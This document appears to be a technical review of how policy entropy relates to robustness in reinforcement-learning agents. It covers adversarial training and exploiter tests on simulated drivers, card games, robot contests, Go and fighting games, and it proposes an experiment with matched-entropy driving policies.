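An adversary that punishes regular choices narrows the gap in value between the options. Suppose a car can pass a slower vehicle on the left, which is worth 1, or on the right, which is worth 0.5. It goes left 99% of the time, and its entropy is 0.06 bits. The slower driver then learns to block one side, which lowers that side's value by 1, and earns a reward for blocking the side the car takes. If the driver blocks the left with probability b, going left is worth 1 − b and going right is worth b −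 0.5, so the gap is 1.5 − 2b. The driver gains by blocking whichever side the car uses more, so the outcome is stable only when the car uses both sides equally. That requires a gap of zero, or b = 0.75, and the car's entropy rises to 1 bit.

The rise depends on an adversary that keeps adapting. If the driver always blocked the left, the car would go right 99% of the time and its entropy would be 0.06 bits again.

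An adversary can also make one response clearly the safest, which widens the gap in value between the actions. If following closely is worth 0.05 more than dropping back, the car chooses between them almost at random, with an entropy of 0.96 bits. Suppose the adversary in front brakes so hard that following closely causes a crash one time in ten, and a crash reduces the reward by 10. Dropping back is then worth 0.95 more than following closely, and the entropy falls to about 0.001 bits.

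Finally, an adversary can push the car into situations it has never encountered, where the action probabilities reflect how the network extrapolates. Suppose a network has learned, at closing speeds up to 10 metres a second, that the advantage of braking grows by 0.02 for each metre per second. If it extends this trend to 40 metres a second, the advantage is 0.8 and the entropy is 0.004 bits, although the car has no experience at that speed. Another network with the same training record could extrapolate differently and act almost at random there. With more training in the new situations, the entropy comes to depend on the rewards the car receives in them.

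These effects can all occur on one drive, so the average entropy may barely change even when the entropy in particular situations changes a lot.

### How entropy protects against changed rewards

A policy trained with an entropy bonus is robust to certain disturbances, and the definition of cross-entropy is enough to prove it for disturbances to the reward. H(π) is the lowest cross-entropy that any forecast q can reach, so with n actions

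Σ π(a) Q(a) + α( H(π) − ln n ) = min over q of Σ π(a) [ Q(a) − α ln( n·q(a) ) ]

The right side describes an adversary that forecasts the policy's action. It lowers the payoff of any action it gives a probability above the uniform 1/n, and raises the payoff of the others. It lowers the policy's expected payoff most when its forecast matches the policy. The left side is the objective with the entropy bonus, minus a constant. The policy that maximises this objective therefore has the best worst-case payoff against this adversary.

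With two actions worth 0.5 and 0, and α = 0.5, a greedy policy earns 0.5 without interference but only 0.15 in the worst case. The policy π*, which takes the better action 73% of the time, earns 0.37 without interference and 0.31 in the worst case. The same argument applies to a whole drive if the objective sums the entropy over every step, because the adversary can choose a separate forecast for each situation.

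The protection is narrow because this adversary can change payoffs but can't brake in front of the car or otherwise alter what happens next. It can lower a favourite action's payoff by at most α ln n, which is 0.00045 per decision for 91 actions and a coefficient of 0.0001. Cornelisse and colleagues penalise a collision by 0.75, over a thousand times as much, though they also rescale their advantages, so the comparison is rough. A policy also loses this protection if it is run greedily after training. In the example, its worst case falls from 0.31 to 0.15.

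### Entropy curves for simulated drivers

*Modeling Cyber-Physical Human Systems* (Albaba and Yildiz, 2019) tracked action entropy while training simulated drivers on a five-lane highway with up to 125 vehicles. It modelled the drivers with level-k reasoning, in which each driver assumes that all the others reason one level below it. A level-0 driver follows a fixed rule that ignores what others might do. Drivers at levels 1 to 3 learn the best response to traffic one level below their own.

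Each driver chooses from seven actions: holding speed, accelerating gently or hard, braking gently or hard, and changing lanes to the left or right. The policies start out uniform, with an entropy of ln 7 = 1.95 nats. At all three levels, entropy fell during training. The average reward settled fairly quickly, but entropy kept falling slowly. Albaba and Yildiz attribute this slow decline to situations that rarely came up. In two common situations, entropy fell to very small values.

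The training algorithm would produce this pattern even if the actions were nearly equal in value. Each update replaces the policy π with

(1 − ε) π + ε π¹

where π¹ puts all its probability on the action with the highest estimated value. If that action stays the same, the combined probability of the other six shrinks by a factor of 1 − ε at every update. With ε = 0.01, the entropy falls from 1.95 to 1.18 nats after 100 updates and to 0.045 after 500, whether the favoured action prevents a crash or saves a little effort. Low entropy in these drivers is therefore no evidence that one action was much better than the rest.

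While one driver learns, all the others keep their policies fixed. The curves therefore show how entropy falls without the added pressure of opponents that adapt.

Albaba and Yildiz also compared the trained policies with more than two thousand recorded drivers on the US-101 freeway. For each situation a driver encountered, they tested whether the driver's actions could plausibly have come from the policy. The three level-k policies together matched more situations than a uniformly random policy, and the gap widened when they excluded situations with few recordings. If a driver had been in a situation only once, the random policy usually passed the test too, because a single action can't rule it out.

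They also raised every probability below 0.01 to 0.01 before the test. A policy that always takes the same one of seven actions would then have an entropy of about 0.32 nats, so the comparison can't show whether near-zero entropy is realistic.

### Big 2 with and without an entropy bonus

In a card game with hidden information, a policy can become nearly deterministic even when the right choice is unclear. Patwa (2026), in *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2*, trained PPO agents in a four-player game in which each player tries to get rid of all their cards first. One policy played all four seats during training. Without an entropy bonus, its average entropy fell steadily, and it often gave its top action a probability above 90%, even when leading the first trick. A player leading a trick has about eight legal plays on average. If one of eight plays has a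 probability of 90%, the entropy is at most 0.75 bits, compared with a maximum of 3.

Larger entropy coefficients kept the policy more random throughout training. Patwa then tested each agent in 1,000 games against three copies of a scripted opponent, so an average player would win 25% of the games.

| Entropy coefficient | Wins against random players (%) | Wins against greedy players (%) | Wins against the strongest script (%) |
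|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.4 | 58.2 | 37.1 |
| 0.05 | 90.1 | 64.8 | 43.5 |
| 0.10 | 87.0 | 60.3 | 39.7 |

The middle setting did best against every opponent. Patwa suggests that a more random policy copes better with uncertainty and avoids becoming predictable. The test can't support the point about predictability, because scripted opponents don't learn and so can't exploit a predictable player. Better exploration during training is a more likely explanation. Each row comes from a single training run, so some of the difference may be luck.

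The choice of training opponent also mattered. With the coefficient at 0.05, an agent trained only against the strongest script won 37.8% of its games against that script, while the self-play agent won 43.5%. Patwa hypothesizes that a deterministic opponent keeps leading the game into the same few situations, so the agent explores too little. If so, training against an opponent with no entropy can limit what the agent learns, even about that opponent.

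### When the adversary's entropy collapses

An adversary trained by reinforcement learning can lose its own entropy, and then it stops finding new weaknesses. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) studies this problem in PAIRED, a method that trains three policies together. A teacher designs mazes or race tracks, and two students, the protagonist and the antagonist, try to solve them. The teacher earns the antagonist's score minus the protagonist's, so it gains nothing from an impossible maze, where both students fail.

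The teacher builds each maze by placing blocks on a grid of 169 cells, and gets its reward only after both students have tried the finished maze. With so little feedback, its entropy collapsed before training ended. It settled on a narrow set of designs, and its mazes became increasingly sparse. Students trained on them did poorly in harder mazes.

The race tracks led to a different failure. The teacher found tracks that the antagonist could drive and the protagonist couldn't, and had no incentive to search for others. After 5 million training steps, the protagonist still couldn't drive simple round tracks.

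The original method used no entropy bonus in these tasks. Mediratta and colleagues added one for the teacher and both students, with coefficients between 0.005 and 0.1. They also tried having the students imitate each other. The table gives the average results on test mazes and tracks, with the better of two forms of imitation in each row. The last column covers rival methods that select or modify random designs instead of training a teacher.

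| Task | No bonus | Bonus | Bonus and imitation | Rival method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes with up to 25 blocks (% solved) | 24 | 45 | 59 | 64 |
| Mazes with up to 60 blocks (% solved) | 21 | 52 | 47 | 61 |
| Race tracks (score) | 26 | 498 | 641 | 531 |

The bonus helped in all three tasks. The teacher and the students received it together, so the results don't show how much of the improvement came from a more varied teacher and how much from students exploring more. But a driving policy could have the same problem if every adversary it meets has learned to use the same tactic, such as braking hard at the same distance.

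### Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play

Two projects trained driving policies against agents that made their task harder, but neither measured action entropy before and after. The more recent is Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play, in which half of the 32 cars in each scene try to raise the epistemic uncertainty U of their three nearest neighbours. The shared network receives each car's role, probing or neutral, as an extra input. At each step, a probing car earns

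bonus = ⅓ Σ ( U(t) − U(t−1) )

Marvi and colleagues reward a probing car for the change in its neighbours' uncertainty, because rewarding the level would give the car a bonus simply for approaching a neighbour that was already uncertain. If the same three neighbours stay nearest throughout an episode, the undiscounted bonuses sum to the neighbours' average uncertainty at the end minus their average at the start, so the probing car earns no bonus for keeping a neighbour uncertain.

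U is the sum of two parts. The first is the disagreement, in nats, between five runs of the network about which action to take. The second is the standard deviation, in reward points, of the same five runs' estimates of future reward. Their relative weight therefore depends on the scale of the reward. A prober can raise the disagreement about actions whether its neighbour's action entropy goes up or down.

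The cars first learn to drive for 750 million training steps without a probing bonus. The bonus then grows steadily until step 1 billion and stays at full strength until training ends at 1.5 billion. In the tests, every car took the neutral role. The policy drove all the cars in 10,000 new Waymo scenes. Marvi and colleagues also tested it without further training on two other collections of recorded traffic, nuPlan and Argoverse 2, where it drove one car among recorded ones. The score is the percentage of cars that reach their goal without a collision, averaged over four training runs.

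| Training method | Waymo score | Waymo collisions (%) | nuPlan score | nuPlan collisions (%) | Argoverse 2 score | Argoverse 2 collisions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 99.29 | 1.92 | 97.97 | 9.61 | 78.03 | 9.66 |
| Uncertainty-driven | 99.41 | 2.25 | 99.12 | 9.53 | 82.39 | 9.84 |
| Entropy-conditioned | 98.33 | 5.12 | 95.67 | 12.40 | 76.92 | 12.82 |

The uncertainty-driven policy had the highest score on all three data sets. Marvi and colleagues call its small lead on Waymo statistically significant at the 5% level, but the rounded figures give a two-sided p-value of about 0.08. The leads on nuPlan and Argoverse 2 are larger, which suggests probing helps most where traffic and maps are unfamiliar. Every method scored low on Argoverse 2, whose maps don't mark road edges. Marvi and colleagues had to approximate the edges, so many legal turns counted as leaving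 the road.

Collisions on Waymo rose from 1.92% to 2.25%, and the share of cars leaving the road rose from 0.87% to 1.13%. Marvi and colleagues argue that the extra collisions come from failed attempts to reach the goal rather than from reckless driving. But if 2.25% of cars collide, at most 97.75% can reach the goal without a collision, yet the score is 99.41%. The collision rate must count something different from the score, such as collisions after a car has reached its goal. Until that difference is explained, the higher score doesn't offset the rise in collisions.

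Of the methods in the study, the entropy-conditioned one comes closest to testing action entropy. It varies the entropy coefficient from car to car and from episode to episode, and gives the network a target entropy level as input. On Waymo, it scored about one percentage point lower than ordinary self-play and had more than twice the collision rate. Marvi and colleagues suggest that an entropy bonus makes cars more varied without directing them towards situations the policy handles badly. They don't report the entropy these cars reached, so the result doesn't show how much randomness causes this harm.

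Other ways of making the cars more varied also lowered the Waymo score. Rewarding five distinguishable driving styles gave 98.36%, and varying the reward weights from car to car, as in the Tartu simulations, gave 94.70%.

Marvi and colleagues then changed one part of the method at a time, which shows how much the small gain on Waymo depends on the details:

| Version | Waymo score |
|---|---|
| Full method | 99.41 |
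| Ordinary self-play with dropout but no probing | 98.50 |
| Probing from the start of training | 98.84 |
| Probing without telling cars their role | 99.18 |
| One neighbour instead of three | 98.97 |
| Ten neighbours instead of three | 98.99 |
| A quarter of cars probing | 99.40 |
| Three quarters of cars probing | 99.04 |

The uncertainty estimate requires dropout, which on its own lowers the score by 0.79 points, but probing more than makes up for this. All the other changes, except using a smaller share of probing cars, lowered the average below that of ordinary self-play.

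Marvi and colleagues also measured how varied the network's internal activity was. They reduced its memory state to three dimensions, divided the resulting space into 8,000 cells and counted the cells the network visited. The uncertainty-driven policy visited 35.7% of the cells, compared with 19.3% for the ordinary policy. They interpret this wider coverage as a richer set of behaviours, which they think explains the better results on new data sets.

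Coverage of internal states doesn't measure action entropy. A network can pass through a thousand internal states and brake with probability 1 in every one, which gives wide coverage and zero entropy, or it can choose between two actions with equal probability from a single internal state. The comparison also doesn't show that probing caused the wider coverage, because the ordinary policy was trained without dropout or role signals, and either could change the network's internal activity.

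The estimate of epistemic uncertainty predicted failure well. Of the tenth of cars with the lowest uncertainty, 1.01% crashed, left the road or failed to finish, compared with 14.96% of the tenth with the highest. Action entropy might also predict failure, but the study didn't test it.

### Adversarially Robust Control

Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden (2021), in *ARC*, trained a car to follow another vehicle on a motorway while the vehicle in front tried to cause a crash. The follower first learned by imitating a simulator's standard driver, which keeps a headway of two seconds. The follower's network takes in its own speed, its speed relative to the leader and the headway, and outputs a single number for the accelerator or brake. The follower therefore has no action entropy before or after adversarial training, which can change its safety only by changing which action it takes.

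The adversary drives in front and receives more reward as the headway shrinks. Kuutti and colleagues limited its speed and braking so that a good follower could always avoid a collision. During joint training, the follower learned to maximise the loss that the adversary was trying to minimise, and received no reward of its own. That loss includes a small bonus for the adversary's entropy. Most versions of the follower were also penalised for departing from the original imitation policy.

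Kuutti and colleagues tested each finished follower in ordinary traffic, then trained five new adversaries against it for 2,500 episodes each. The last column gives the average number of collisions per adversary.

| Follower | Average headway in ordinary traffic (seconds) | Collisions in ordinary traffic | Collisions with a new adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 1.99 | 0 | 800 |
| One fixed adversary, no penalty | 21.08 | 0 | 0 |
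| One fixed adversary | 3.30 | 55 | 2,490 |
| One learning adversary | 2.02 | 0 | 1,150 |
| 5 learning adversaries | 1.99 | 0 | 456 |
| 25 learning adversaries | 1.99 | 0 | 78 |
| 50 learning adversaries | 1.99 | 0 | 320 |

All seven followers have zero action entropy, yet their crash rates against the new adversaries ranged from zero to nearly 100% of episodes. The follower that never crashed kept an average distance of 585 metres from the vehicle in front. It is safe in this test and easy to predict, but on a busy road other cars would keep filling the gap. Kuutti and colleagues call its driving overly conservative.

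The penalty for leaving the imitation policy brought the follower closer, but the version trained against one fixed adversary learned to counter only that adversary. It crashed even in ordinary traffic, and almost every time against new adversaries. Even a follower trained against one adversary that kept learning crashed more often against new adversaries than the original follower did. Training against 25 learning adversaries cut collisions by 90% and barely changed ordinary driving. Kuutti and colleagues suggest that training against 50 worked less well because the total number of training episodes was fixed, which left each adversary with too few.

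The gain from 25 adversaries fits the idea that a varied set of threats exposes more weaknesses. It also shows that a policy can become much more robust without becoming more random. In car-following there is usually a safe response to hard braking, so the follower doesn't need to be unpredictable to the adversary.

### Comparing a policy with a reference

Since entropy can't distinguish a good deterministic follower from a bad one, a diagnosis also needs some standard for the right action. Han, Zhang and Meng (2026), in *Policy Optimality Measurement for Multi-Vehicle Decision-Making*, propose such a standard for groups of connected cars that share a common goal. They estimate the value of each combination of actions with Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible continuations and concentrates on the promising ones. The formula for π*, with a temperature κ in place of α, then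 turns these values into a reference policy ρ. The score of a learned policy π is

M = exp( −KL(ρ‖π) )

A score of 1 means the policy matches the reference exactly, and a score near 0 means it almost never takes some action that is important in the reference. Each car chooses whether to change lanes and whether to change speed, and Han and colleagues also score these two choices separately. A policy that brakes sensibly but never changes lanes would have a good speed score and a poor lane score.

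They report that the separate scores revealed biases in existing training methods, as well as policies with high success rates but mediocre average behaviour. They also mention evaluations in which algorithms reached a 100% success rate by waiting instead of negotiating. Similarly, the follower with the 21-second headway looks ideal if judged only by its collision record.

The score can distinguish between policies that have the same entropy. Suppose the reference merges into a gap with probability 0.9 and waits with probability 0.1. A car that merges with probability 0.999 and one that waits with probability 0.999 both have an entropy of 0.011 bits, but the first scores 0.69 and the second scores 0.003.

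But the score also penalises low entropy itself. A car that merges with probability 0.7 takes the better action less often than the car that merges almost every time, yet it scores higher, at 0.89. A fully deterministic policy scores zero even if it always chooses the best action, because the reference gives every action some probability.

The test's strictness depends on the temperature κ. When two actions differ in value by 0.5, a car that picks either one with equal probability scores 0.52 if κ is 0.1 and 0.90 if κ is 0.5. If adversarial training changed a car's score, one would therefore have to check whether the car was making better choices or its randomness had only moved closer to the level set by κ.

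## Trained opponents and the weaknesses that entropy does not show

A tester can look for weaknesses in a finished policy with an exploiter test. The tester freezes the policy, trains an opponent against it, and records how often the opponent wins or makes the policy fail.

### The exploiter test

Freezing the policy turns the search into an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, because the opponent can treat the policy as part of its environment. If the opponent takes action a in state x, the frozen policy draws its own action b with probability π(b|x), and the next state is y with probability

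Σ π(b|x) P(y|x,a,b)

where the sum runs over all actions b. The opponent can learn with a standard algorithm such as PPO. It has to play against the policy many times, but it doesn't need access to the network.

A trained opponent's win rate gives only a lower bound on exploitability, because exploitability is defined by the best possible opponent. If the trained opponent wins 60% of its games against a policy, where equilibrium play would hold it to 50%, the best possible opponent would win at least 60% and perhaps much more. If the trained opponent wins only 50%, the policy may have no weakness to exploit, or the training may have missed one that another run would find.

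The policy's average entropy is a poor predictor of how such a test will turn out, because an exploiter can steer towards rare situations that barely affect the average. For example, a situation that occurs once in 10,000 steps contributes at most 4.51/10,000 = 0.00045 nats to the average entropy of a policy with 91 actions. If the policy handles that situation badly and an exploiter can cause it in every episode, the policy may fail nearly every time.

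### Losing to an opponent that has fallen over

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) ran exploiter tests on simulated robots that compete in pairs. The robots with frozen policies, called victims, had trained for 680 to 1,360 million steps against earlier versions of their opponents. Each adversary trained for only 20 million steps, with no entropy bonus.

In one game, a humanoid runner tries to reach a finish line and a humanoid blocker tries to stop it. The adversarial blocker falls to the ground in a contorted position and never stands up, yet the runner usually falls over without being touched. To find out why, Gleave and colleagues hid the blocker from the runner by replacing the blocker's position in the runner's observations with a fixed, typical one.

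| Runner | Wins for a normal blocker (%) | Wins for the adversary (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Sees the blocker | 47 | 86 |
| Doesn't see the blocker | 78 | 1 |

Seeing the blocker helps the runner against a normal opponent but greatly worsens its performance against the adversary. The adversary therefore wins through what the runner observes rather than by physically blocking it.

The adversary also produced unusual activity inside the victims' networks. Gleave and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the activity from normal games, and the activity from games against adversaries was the least likely under that model. But opponents that moved at random produced activity that was almost as unlikely, and they won less than 1% of games in this task and in sumo wrestling, though random and motionless opponents won 30% to 50% in a penalty shoot-out. Unfamiliar observations alone were therefore seldom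 enough to defeat a victim, and the adversary had to find ones that led to a bad response.

In sumo, a robot that falls over loses, so the adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. Against two other victims, the adversary won 62% and 45% of games, fewer than the best normal opponent won. Adversaries did much worse when both wrestlers had four legs. Gleave and colleagues suggest that a victim is easier to attack when its opponent controls more of what it observes. The opponent's joint positions take up 15 numbers in the observation for a four-legged robot and 24 for a humanoid. But a four-legged robot is probably also harder to topple, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the observation.

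These victims sample their actions from a learned distribution, and Gleave and colleagues don't report its entropy. The experiment with the hidden blocker suggests that the runner failed because it responded wrongly to a rare situation. A more random runner would have been harder to predict, but it would still have had to stay on its feet when it saw the fallen blocker.

Training the runner further against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate from 87% to about 10%. A runner that trained only against the adversary lost its ability to play against the normal blocker. Training against both worked better, although the normal blocker's win rate still rose from 48% to 57%. Gleave and colleagues then trained new adversaries against the retrained runners, which won at least as often as the original adversary. The new adversaries won by lying down and tripping the runners, so the retraining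 did seem to keep the sight of a fallen opponent from disrupting the runners' play.

### Go and deterministic play

Trained adversaries have also beaten Go programs that are stronger than human champions. *SUB-PLAY* (Ma, Dai et al., 2024) cites a success rate of over 77% and adds that the same adversaries lose to ordinary amateurs. The adversaries won by finding positions that the programs handled badly.

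Predictability alone doesn't explain these defeats, because Go has an optimal deterministic strategy. Both players see the whole board, they take turns, and no move depends on chance. If the rules forbid repeated positions, every game must end, so one could in principle work backwards from the finished games to find a best move in every position. Knowing these moves in advance wouldn't help the opponent, as with the winning strategy in Dark Hex.

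A Go program that loses to an adversary must therefore have made at least one bad move. If the program is deterministic, the mistake is easier to exploit repeatedly, because the opponent can replay a winning game move for move. Adding randomness might make the mistake less frequent, but it could also introduce new mistakes.

Ma and colleagues studied team games in which the attackers see only part of what is happening. Retraining the victims against the adversaries did not stop the attacks. Fine-tuning the victims, or using an ensemble of several policies, made the attacks only moderately less effective.

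An ensemble can make a team less predictable even if each of its policies is deterministic. Suppose a defender picks one of five policies at random before each game, and an adversary always beats one of them but wins only half its games against the others. The adversary's win rate is then 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 60%. But if all five policies have the same weakness, the adversary wins every game. Ma and colleagues recommend making ensembles more diverse and updating policies regularly. They point out that a manufacturer may leave a policy unchanged for months or years, and during that time an attack that works on one customer's robots also works on every other customer's.

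### Training against a population

Retraining against one adversary may fail because that adversary exposes too few of the policy's weaknesses. In *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, Czempin and Gleave (2022) instead trained each policy against many opponents that all kept learning. They froze each policy after 25 million steps, then trained new adversaries against it for up to 50 million.

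One test was Laser Tag, a game in which two players on a grid score by hitting each other with a beam. Adversaries needed fewer than 15 million steps on average to outperform policies trained by ordinary self-play, although they did not outperform every one. Against policies trained with 80 opponents, they needed almost twice as many steps. But training each of these policies and its 80 opponents took 81 × 25 million steps, or about 2 billion in total.

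With more training, adversaries eventually outperformed the population-trained policies on average. Against the self-play policies, the average adversary got worse after 20 million steps, so by the end of the test these policies looked more robust than the population-trained ones. Czempin and Gleave suspect that the adversaries' training was unstable. A tester should therefore keep the best version of each adversary, not just the last, and measure it in new games so that a lucky score isn't mistaken for a weakness in the policy.

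The other test was Simple Push, in which one player knows which of two landmarks is the target and the other has to infer it. Czempin and Gleave found no successful adversaries in the original game. They then added a channel that let the players send each other one of 50 messages. The messages had no effect on the game or the score, so the best policy was to ignore them. With this channel, adversaries playing the informed role earned almost twice the usual return against self-play policies.

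Two training opponents were enough to bring these adversaries' returns back to a normal level when the adversaries trained for as long as their victims. Adversaries that trained twice as long gained only a modest advantage. Czempin and Gleave suggest that the number of opponents needed depends on how many broad strategies a game allows. Simple Push allows few, while traffic probably allows many more.

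### Exploiters in a fighting game

*FightLadder* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2024) tested several more elaborate training methods in *Street Fighter*, a one-on-one fighting video game. The policies' only input is the screen image. The most elaborate method, league training, keeps a growing pool of earlier agents and trains some agents specifically to beat the main one.

For each method, Li and colleagues froze the best agent for each side of the screen and trained PPO exploiters against it. The ratings in the table use the Elo system from chess, in which a larger rating gap means a higher expected win rate for the stronger player.

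| Training method | Elo rating (left, right) | Exploiter's wins (%) (left, right) |
|---|---|---|
| League training | 1682, 1503 | 94, 94 |
| PSRO | 1262, 1517 | 97, 88 |
| IPPO | 1082, 1164 | 96, 91 |
| IPPO with players learning at different speeds | 1080, 919 | 96, 90 |
| Fictitious self-play (against a mixture of past versions) | 1079, 1150 | 100, 95 |
| PPO against the built-in opponent only | – | 99, 99 |

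A high rating gave an agent little protection against an opponent trained to beat it. The left-side league agent is rated 518 points above the right-side IPPO agent, which implies that it would win about 95% of their games. Yet an exploiter trained against the league agent beat it 94% of the time, even though the league agent had already trained among exploiters. At equilibrium, a player in a symmetric game would win half the time.

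Human players could also beat the trained agents fairly consistently with simple tactics, such as blocking and then kicking low at the right moment. The same tactic keeps working, which suggests that the agents have a regular habit, but they may never have learned the right defence. Unlike in Go, the players act at the same time, so good play may require some randomness. To tell these explanations apart, we would need to know whether any fixed response beats the low kick.

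### Attacks on frozen drivers

In driving, a crash during an exploiter test can have several causes. The car may be predictable. If it always dodges left, an adversary who moves left first hits it every time, but would hit it only half the time if the car dodged left or right with equal probability. The car may also respond wrongly, for example by accelerating when another car approaches at an odd angle. Making this response slightly more random barely helps, because a car that accelerates in 90% of these encounters instead of all of them still crashes in 90% of them. Finally, the adversary may drive so aggressively that no response could prevent the crash, in which case the crash reveals no weakness in the policy, whatever its entropy.

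Adversarially Robust Control, the car-following study with the zero-entropy followers, ruled out unavoidable crashes by limiting the adversary's speed and braking. In most other driving tests, the cause of a crash is less clear.

*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) presents ADV-0, a method that tests a car against dangerous paths taken by another vehicle. A traffic model generates several candidate paths for that vehicle. ADV-0 estimates the tested car's return J against each path and picks one with probability proportional to exp(−J/τ), so at a low temperature τ it nearly always picks the path with the lowest estimated return. ADV-0 also trains the traffic model to generate harmful paths more often, with a penalty for moving too far from realistic traffic.

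The table gives the percentage of scenes in which the tested car crashed.

| Tested car | Recorded traffic | ADV-0 | Heuristic adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats a recorded drive | – | 91.1 | 100 |
| Intelligent Driver Model | 19.0 | 45.8 | 74.7 |
| Trained with PPO | 16.8 | 40.7 | 69.6 |

The car that repeats a recorded drive is the clearest example of regular behavior. It can't react, so an adversary only has to cross its known path. The Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) is a formula that sets a car's acceleration from its speed and the gap to the vehicle ahead. A car driven by IDM is also deterministic, but it crashed half as often because it responds to the other vehicle.

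Predictability also helps ADV-0 choose its attacks. It estimates the car's return by comparing each candidate path with the car's most recent drives in the same scene, which works only if the car drives similarly next time. In a separate check with a car that reacts to the adversary, attacks chosen this way reduced the car's return to 29.9, while attacks chosen using full simulations reduced it to 27.6. Using past drives therefore achieved most of the reduction that full simulations did. Whether a car with higher entropy would be harder to attack this way is an open question.

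Because ADV-0 aims to lower the car's total reward, it also caused failures without a crash, such as the car stalling at a junction. Many of the crashes may have been unavoidable. To check this, a tester could replay the adversary's path, which is generated in advance, and search the car's possible actions for one that avoids the collision.

Retraining gives some indirect evidence that some of the crashes were avoidable. Averaged over six training algorithms, policies trained in recorded traffic crashed in 37.4% of ADV-0's scenes, and policies trained against ADV-0 crashed in 28.9%. These scenes appear to come from a weaker version of ADV-0 whose traffic model doesn't keep learning, since the average rewards match those reported for that version. The full version lowered the retrained policies' reward by another 2.5%. Retraining worked best with a moderate temperature. When ADV-0 always chose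 the worst path, the policies learned less, probably because the attacks were too hard for them early in training.

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation as Evolution*, generated attacks with a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into realistic traffic in many small steps. At each step, their method pushes a few selected vehicles towards a collision with the tested car. They tested the IDM, a planner that follows rules about lanes, and BITS, which is partly learned.

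| Planner | Runs with a crash (%) | Front impact (%) | Side impact (%) | Rear impact (%) | Impact speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane rules | 51.4 | 11.4 | 42.9 | 28.6 | 2.1 |
| IDM | 51.4 | 25.7 | 24.7 | 25.7 | 2.2 |
| BITS | 25.7 | 17.1 | 20.0 | 17.1 | 19.7 |

The rates for the types of impact add up to more than the crash rate, so a single run can apparently count under several types. Nearly all the percentages are multiples of 1/35, so each row may come from as few as 35 runs.

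The planner with lane rules had mostly side impacts. Guo and colleagues infer that other vehicles exploited its rigid lane keeping by cutting in. That would be a regular habit, but a car that stays in its lane may also have had no room to move away. The IDM crashed about equally often in every direction, which doesn't point to any single habit. BITS crashed half as often, but at about nine times the speed, and impact energy grows with the square of the speed. Guo and colleagues think BITS fails to anticipate aggressive manoeuvres at high speed, which would be a wrong response to a rare situation.

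The researchers didn't check directly whether the crashes were avoidable. But after they retrained the planner with lane rules on the generated scenes, its crash rate fell by 30% to 37.5% in scenes not used for retraining, so at least some of the crashes were probably avoidable.

Fan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles*, disagree with ADV-0's choice of reward. They argue that an adversary trained to lower the car's whole reward may only make the ride slow or uncomfortable, so they reward theirs only for collisions. Their adversary falsifies the car's observations, which include its own speed and the positions of the six nearest vehicles, instead of driving another vehicle. It plans its changes over many steps so that small errors can build up into a crash.

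In this case, the policy's weakness is that it responds wrongly to false information. We learn little from such attacks about what a rival driver could exploit, because a driver can move its own car but can't change what another car measures. To protect the policy, Fan and colleagues limit its collision risk and train it to act similarly whether or not the adversary has altered the observation. They report a success rate at least 27.9% better than earlier methods. The requirement to act similarly doesn't determine the policy's entropy, since a policy that always brakes and one that always acts at random would both fully meet it.

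An attack can also target entropy directly. *ARB4WM* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for robots that plan with learned models of their surroundings, includes attacks that make small changes to camera images to raise the entropy of the robot's policy.

### An experiment with matched policies

Testing whether low entropy itself makes a car exploitable requires policies that drive equally well but differ in entropy. A researcher could train several policies at each of several entropy coefficients, then keep those with similar collision rates, speeds and success rates in ordinary traffic. The researcher should measure every policy's entropy on the same recorded observations and report conflicts separately.

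These policies would differ in more than their entropy, because the coefficient also affects what a policy learns. In Hanabi, greedy agents with practically zero entropy performed very differently with unfamiliar partners depending on the coefficient used in training. The researcher should therefore also run each network both greedily and by sampling its actions, so that only the entropy differs. Sampling may cause extra crashes in ordinary traffic, so this comparison is fair only for networks that drive about equally well either way.

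Each frozen policy would then face several new exploiters with equal training and the same limits on speed and braking. The researcher would replay every crash and count it only if a search finds an action that would have avoided it. Some exploiters should earn a reward for getting through a junction first. If they were all rewarded only for crashes, a car that always yields would get a perfect score, even though other drivers can easily take advantage of it.

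Three separate scores would keep different kinds of predictability apart:

- **Forecasting:** the average surprise of a network that predicts the car's path from what a bystander can see.
- **Cross-play:** the rate of crashes and deadlocks with policies from other training runs and with models of human drivers.
- **Induced failure:** the rate of avoidable crashes and lost turns with the best exploiter, minus the rate with an ordinary driver in the same position.

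If regular habits are the main weakness, greedy cars should be easier to forecast and fail more often against exploiters than cars that sample their actions from the same networks. If wrong responses to rare situations matter more, the two versions should fail about equally often, and further training in those situations should reduce failures even if entropy stays the same.

Sampling could also make a policy look safer than it is. Random actions make an exploiter's reward noisier, so the exploiter may need more training to find the same weakness. The researcher could check this by testing each exploiter against both versions of the network and by extending the training until the failure rates level off. With 1,000 test episodes, a failure rate of 20% has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points. Differences between training runs are likely to be larger, so training more policies at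 each coefficient would be better than running more episodes with each policy.
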